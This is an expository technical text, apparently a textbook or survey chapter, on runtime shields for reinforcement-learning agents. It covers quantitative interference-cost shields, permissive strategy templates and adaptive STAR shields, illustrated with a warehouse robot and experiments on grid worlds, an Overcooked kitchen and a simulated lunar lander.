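Choosing actions at random can take far too long to produce a delivery. With a fixed deadline, the shield leaves the robot alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. A shield can also push gradually harder, so that a delivery becomes more likely the longer the robot puts it off. The designer then has to decide how much interference to accept for a delivery and which actions to encourage.

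### Putting a price on interference

A safety shield has to intervene when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable. If the aim is good performance, there is usually no such moment, because one missed intervention does little harm. Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games*, therefore give every run two costs, both averaged over its steps. The behaviour cost measures how badly the system does its job, and the interference cost measures how much the shield changes the agent's actions. A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines the two, and the value of a shield is its expected cost with the worst possible agent:

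value = sup E[λ · interference + (1 − λ) · behaviour], where the supremum is over all agents.

The best shield is the one with the lowest value. Finding it means solving a game between the shield and the agent on a probabilistic model of the environment. The solution depends only on the model's current state, so the shield is a lookup table.

The main example is a learned controller for traffic lights. The model records the lengths of the four queues at a junction, up to a limit such as five cars, and the behaviour cost at each step is the length of the longest queue. If the controller keeps the north–south lights green forever, the other two queues fill up and the cost stays at 5. Changing the lights would lower this cost, so the shield may intervene even though the controller has broken no safety rule. In simulated road networks, these shields improved the controllers' performance in the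 kind of traffic used for training, and improved it more in unfamiliar traffic. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) uses the same kind of weighted average for shields that each control a single junction.

For the robot, the result depends on how the engineer measures idleness. Assume that the crossing is always clear, that the shield already blocks the ramp and the storeroom, and that the robot always tries to wait. Each changed action costs 1, and λ is 0.9. Suppose first that every step away from the delivery point G also costs 1:

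- Leaving the robot alone costs 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 per step.
- Forcing every delivery takes two changed actions in every three steps, and the robot is away from G for two of the three. This costs 0.9 · 2/3 + 0.1 · 2/3 ≈ 0.67 per step.

The best shield therefore lets the robot wait forever. Forcing deliveries becomes cheaper only if λ is below 1/3.

Now suppose that the behaviour cost at each step is the number of steps since the last delivery, up to a limit of 20. Leaving the robot alone then costs 0.1 · 20 = 2 per step. Forcing one delivery every L steps, for L up to 21, costs

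0.9 · 2/L + 0.1 · (L − 1)/2,

which is lowest at L = 6, where it is 0.55. The best shield lets the robot wait for three steps and then forces it through. This is the same allowance as under the filter F₃, but here it follows from the costs instead of the size of the map. An engineer who can say what a late parcel costs has a good reason for choosing this number. An engineer who gets the costs wrong may end up with a shield that never enforces a delivery.

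### Strategy templates

To push the robot, a shield also needs to know which actions lead to the goal. The takeover strategy lists a single action for each state and so leaves the agent no choice. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, replace it with a strategy template, a short list of conditions that infinitely many winning strategies meet. A template has three parts:

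- Unsafe actions, which the agent must never take.
- Co-live actions, which it may take only finitely often, so it has to give them up eventually.
- Live groups, which are sets of actions to take again and again. If the agent keeps returning to states where a group offers an action, it must keep taking some action from that group.

If the crossing is always clear, the template for "never crash and keep delivering" has two unsafe actions, entering the storeroom and taking the ramp. It has two live groups, {go forward at A} and {cross at B}, and no co-live actions.

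Any robot that follows this template delivers infinitely often. It can't stay at G, so it visits A or B infinitely often. If it keeps visiting A, it must keep going forward, so it also keeps visiting B. If it keeps visiting B, it must keep crossing. The template doesn't limit how many times the robot waits between crossings, so it may wait a thousand times before one crossing and a million times before the next.

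The algorithm finds the live groups by working backwards from the goal, as in the takeover strategy, and collecting the actions that lead one stage closer to it. For a Büchi objective such as GF delivered, its running time is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. In the worst case, the algorithm is no slower than the standard method for finding a single winning strategy.

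Suppose the building also has a tunnel from A straight to G, and the manager wants the robot to stay away from B from some point on. The delivery task has one live group, {take the tunnel at A, cross at B}, and the robot has to keep using at least one of them. The manager's request makes two actions co-live: going forward at A and waiting at B. A robot that follows both templates may use the crossing for a while, but eventually it delivers only through the tunnel.

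The engineer computed the two templates separately and then combined them, which doesn't always work. Without the tunnel, the delivery task would require the robot to go forward again and again, and the manager's request would require it to stop. When Anand and colleagues' algorithm finds such a conflict, it adds the requirement that the agent eventually avoid the state where the conflict occurs, and computes the templates again. Here that fails, as it should, because no robot can satisfy both the delivery task and the manager's request.

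In other cases the algorithm may miss a solution that exists. It doesn't solve the problem exactly because deciding the winner is NP-complete even for two parity objectives. In tests on 1,400 games adapted from a synthesis competition, it found the complete winning region every time. It was also much faster than an existing solver when many objectives arrived one after another.

Templates leave out some winning strategies. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) notes that safety has most permissive controllers but liveness does not, and templates can't supply one either. Suppose B also has a conveyor belt that carries the robot either to G or back to B, as the environment chooses. One winning strategy is to try the belt after each delivery and cross only if the belt brings the robot back. If the belt goes to G every time, the robot delivers forever without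 ever crossing by itself, which violates the template's requirement that it keep crossing.

An engineer can turn a template into a complete strategy by deleting the unsafe and co-live actions and rotating through the rest. In the original warehouse, the robot would alternate between waiting and going forward at A, and rotate through waiting, going back and crossing at B. It would deliver on every eighth step, instead of every third step on the direct route. But the robot would again act without regard to the agent's choices. The template itself is more useful for a shield because it specifies what the robot has to do repeatedly but leaves the timing open.

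*Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier et al., 2026) extends templates to games in which both sides move at the same time. In its example, a robot has to enter a target area alone while a second robot moves around the same grid. If the first robot always moved in the same direction from a given position, the second could always block it, so the first has to choose at random. For a live group, the probabilities of the required actions must then add up to infinity over infinitely many visits, which is the same condition that decides whether fading exploration is enough. For co-live actions, the sum must stay finite.

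The first robot can also learn from how the second one behaves. When it chose both directions equally often, it needed about three steps to reach the target area. When it observed its opponent and adjusted its probabilities within the template, it got there noticeably sooner against some opponents. The extension covers safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives (the last require the agent to stay in a given set from some point on), but not parity objectives in general.

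### How the pressure builds up

A template doesn't specify when a shield should act, so *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) uses counters to decide this. Its shields, called Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs), work with agents that give each action a probability, as many learned policies do. The shields change these probabilities gradually.

The engineer sets two numbers. The enforcement parameter γ determines how fast the pressure grows, and the threshold θ determines when an unlikely action becomes impossible. At each step, the shield does the following:

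1. It reads the agent's probability μ(a) for every action a in the current state.
2. It looks up its counters. For each live group, the counter n records how often the agent has been in a state where the group offers an action and has chosen something else, since it last took an action from the group. For each co-live action, the counter m records how often the agent has taken it so far.
3. It gives each action a new weight. The weight is 0 for an unsafe action, μ(a) − γm for a co-live action, μ(a) + γn for an action in a live group, and μ(a) for any other action.
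4. It normalises the weights, which means that it replaces negative weights with 0 and divides by the total, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It sets every result that is at most θ to 0 and normalises once more.
6. It draws the action from the resulting distribution and updates the counters.

Suppose the robot is at B, the crossing is clear, and the robot's policy is to wait with probability 0.98, cross with probability 0.01 and go back with probability 0.01. Let γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After n refusals to cross, the weight of crossing is 0.01 + 0.1n and the total weight is 1 + 0.1n. The chance of crossing before the cut-off is therefore

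(0.01 + 0.1n)/(1 + 0.1n).

| Refusals so far | Cross, before cut-off | Wait, before cut-off | Go back, before cut-off | Final chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.891 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.340 | 0.653 | 0.007 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.505 | 0.490 | 0.005 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.835 | 0.163 | 0.002 | 0.84 |
| 185 | 0.949 | 0.0503 | 0.0005 | 0.95 |
| 186 | 0.949 | 0.0500 | 0.0005 | 1 |

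Without the shield, the robot would need an average of 100 choices at B to cross. With the shield, the robot refuses to cross about four times on average, and the chance that it refuses fifteen times in a row is about 1 in 2,000. After 186 refusals, waiting falls to the threshold and crossing is the only action left. The chance of reaching that point is below 1 in 10¹⁷⁰, but the threshold still makes the guarantee sure instead of almost sure.

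In the first row of the table, the robot's own 1% chance of crossing is below the threshold, so the shield makes the robot less likely to cross on the first choice. A smaller θ avoids this but delays the point at which crossing becomes certain. With θ = 0.005, that takes 1,950 refusals. Too large a θ is worse because it can leave the robot with no action. For example, if three actions are equally likely and θ is 0.4, the cut-off removes all of them. This can't happen if θ is below one divided by the number of available actions, since at least one action always has that much probability.

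### A deadline that adapts to the agent

Like any filter that guarantees deliveries, STARs set a deadline for them. The more strongly the agent's policy prefers to wait, the later that deadline is. If the robot waited or crossed with probability 0.5 each, crossing would become certain after 90 refusals instead of 186. The extra time is reasonable if the agent has learned something useful about when to cross, but an agent that has wrongly learned to wait gets it too.

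There is also a limit that holds for every agent. In a longer version of the paper with proofs, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) show that the counter of a live group never exceeds

K = (1/θ − 1)/γ,

as long as this is at least 1. For θ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, K is 190. We can use K to work out the longest time a delivery can take in the warehouse when the crossing is always clear. The most obstructive agent waits K times at A before it goes forward, then goes back from B, and repeats this until it has refused to cross K times. It reaches B K + 1 times, and each approach takes K + 1 steps. Adding the K steps back and the final crossing gives at most (K + 1)(K + 2) steps from A to G.

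| γ, with θ = 0.05 | Most refusals per live group | Longest time from A to G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 420 steps |
| 0.1 | 190 | 36,672 steps |
| 0.01 | 1,900 | 3,615,702 steps |

These are worst-case times, and a typical delivery takes a small fraction of them. The worst-case times grow with the square of K here because the route has two stages, and they would grow faster on a route with more stages. An engineer who needs a firm deadline of ten steps would do better to add a step counter to the safety game.

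If forklifts use the crossing, the model has separate states for B with a clear crossing and B with a forklift in the way, and the action "cross" is available only in the first. The counter then rises only when the robot could cross but doesn't. A long blockage therefore adds no pressure to cross, and the shield never pushes the robot into a forklift.

The engineer can change γ while the robot is running. Anand and colleagues suggest a high value when the goal is urgent, such as reaching a charger on a low battery, and a low value at other times. The weight λ in Avni and colleagues' shield can't be changed during the run, because the engineer fixes it before computing the shield. A high λ can also stop deliveries altogether, whereas a low γ only delays them.

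This holds only if γ doesn't keep shrinking. Suppose an engineer lowered γ after every refusal to keep γn at 0.01. The normalised chance of crossing would then stay at about 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the shield would block crossing every time and the robot would never deliver.

The shield can also handle new tasks and failed actions while the robot operates. It can add a new task's template to the existing one if the templates don't conflict and the robot is in the winning region for all its tasks together. If an action fails permanently, the shield treats it as unsafe, and if it fails only occasionally, the shield leaves it out temporarily. In the building with the tunnel, a robot that finds the tunnel closed can use the crossing without any new computation, because the live group contains both.

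### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem of Anand and colleagues is that every shielded run starting in the winning region satisfies the objective. The objective can be any ω-regular one, including any formula of linear temporal logic. The result holds surely or almost surely, depending on how the engineer computes the template. The sure version treats all randomness in the environment as an opponent's choices. The almost-sure version keeps it random, so we can count on the crossing clearing again as long as that always has a positive probability.

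The proof follows the three parts of the template. The shield gives unsafe actions probability zero. With a fixed γ, a co-live action loses all its weight after at most about 1/γ uses (ten for γ = 0.1). If the agent kept avoiding a live group, the counter would grow until every alternative fell to the threshold.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The shield needs the correct transition graph, meaning which states each action can lead to. It doesn't need the probabilities, the rewards or the inner workings of the policy.
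- The run has to start in the winning region. A robot that is already in the storeroom gets no help.
- The agent has to give every action a positive probability. Otherwise it might put all its probability on the ramp, and after the shield had removed the ramp there would be nothing left to normalise. The engineer can meet this condition by adding a tiny probability to every action.

A second theorem concerns minimal interference. The usual definition doesn't work for liveness, so Anand and colleagues compare probabilities instead. For any number of steps l and any ε > 0, γ and θ can be chosen small enough that the shield lowers the probability of each l-step history that could still lead to success by at most ε.

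For example, without the shield the robot waits 100 times in a row at B with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. With γ = 0.1, this almost never happens. With γ = 0.000001 and θ = 0.005, the probability is again about 0.13, but crossing becomes certain only after 195 million refusals. The engineer can thus make the shield change the agent's behaviour as little as they like over any fixed time, but the guarantee then takes effect very late.

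The third result is that if every state is in the winning region, then for small enough γ and θ the shield lowers the agent's discounted return by at most ε. This follows from the previous theorem, because with discounting almost all of the return comes from the early steps, which the shield hardly changes.

Average reward per step counts late steps as much as early ones, so it needs a further condition. For a Büchi objective, the states must be strongly connected, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The condition is somewhat stricter for parity objectives in general. In the warehouse, A, B and G are strongly connected. Suppose the robot earns 1 each time it waits at A and nothing otherwise. Each delivery takes three steps, so if the robot waits m times between deliveries, its average reward is m/(m + 3), which is 0.90 for m = 27 and 0.99 for m = 297. With a large enough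 m, the robot can get arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1 and still deliver infinitely often.

In a building with no route from G back to A, the robot would keep making deliveries in a separate hall, where waiting earns nothing. A single trip to G would then reduce its long-run average reward to 0, and a smaller γ could only postpone the trip. The shield can't avoid this loss, because the task requires the robot to leave the place where it earns its reward.

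A robot that meets these conditions could deliver infinitely often and still do so too rarely to be useful. Anand and colleagues therefore also show that, in the sure version, suitable settings guarantee a minimum frequency of visits to the goal. The engineer has to balance frequent visits against keeping the reward close to the original, and the theorems don't determine which γ gives an acceptable balance for a particular robot.

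### Grid worlds and kitchens

Anand and colleagues measured this trade-off on 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. The robot's original policy maximised its average reward and ignored the goal cells it was supposed to keep visiting. The rewarding cells were close to the goal cells in 194 grids and far away in the other 189. The robot took 100,000 steps on each grid.

With a larger γ, the robot visited the goal more often and earned a lower average reward. The reward fell more when the goal was far away, because each visit kept the robot away from the rewarding cells for longer. To keep the reward equally close to the maximum, the engineer has to choose a smaller γ for a distant goal than for a near one.

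The comparison method added random noise to the same policy. Like any fair agent on such grids, the noisy robot visits the goal infinitely often with probability one, but it wandered all over the grid and reached the goal only by chance. At a similar average reward, the robot with STARs visited the goal much more often. Even with more noise, the noisy robot's visits remained very infrequent.

This is good evidence that directed pressure works better than random exploration, but random exploration is easy to beat. Anand and colleagues couldn't compare STARs with the quantitative shield of Avni and colleagues, because its software isn't publicly available. They also didn't test a simple counter that takes over after a fixed number of steps. Such a counter would also send the robot straight to the goal, so the experiment doesn't show how much increasing the pressure gradually helps.

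A second test measured how well the computation scales. In *Overcooked*, a cooking game that researchers use to study cooperation, two agents collect ingredients and serve soups in a kitchen. The added requirement was to keep producing soups that follow certain recipes. The game graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing the shield, which happens once before deployment, took up to about an hour. The graphs listed every possible arrangement of the kitchen, so a model that grouped similar states could be much smaller.

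### Landing on the pad

The third experiment tested STARs with a badly wrong model. It used a simulated lunar lander that steers with its thrusters and has a full state of eight continuous dimensions. Anand and colleagues trained a policy to land without crashing, but not at any particular place, and then put a landing pad at a random position. They tested whether the shield could bring the lander down on the pad if the policy was not retrained.

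The model behind the shield was a 60-by-60 grid that recorded only the lander's horizontal and vertical position. In this model, each action moves the lander exactly one cell down, left, right or up. A real lander keeps drifting after a thruster stops, so the same action can have quite different effects. The safety shield in the comparison kept the lander from leaving the area or landing outside the pad, but didn't steer it towards the pad.

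| Controller | Landed on the pad, out of 200 attempts | Average steps to a successful landing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy, no shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield roughly tripled the number of successful landings by blocking attempts to land elsewhere, but the lander took longer to come down. STARs also pushed the lander towards the pad, and made landings more frequent and faster. The lander still relied on the trained policy to land gently, because the grid contains no information about how to do that.

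The correctness theorem doesn't guarantee that the lander will always reach the pad, because the theorem requires the true transition graph and the grid only approximates it. The lander reached the pad in 87% of 200 attempts. The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference from 31%. But the 87% is for a well-chosen γ, and it could change with a different γ, a stronger wind or a heavier lander. An engineer who uses STARs with such a rough model has to test the system again after every change.
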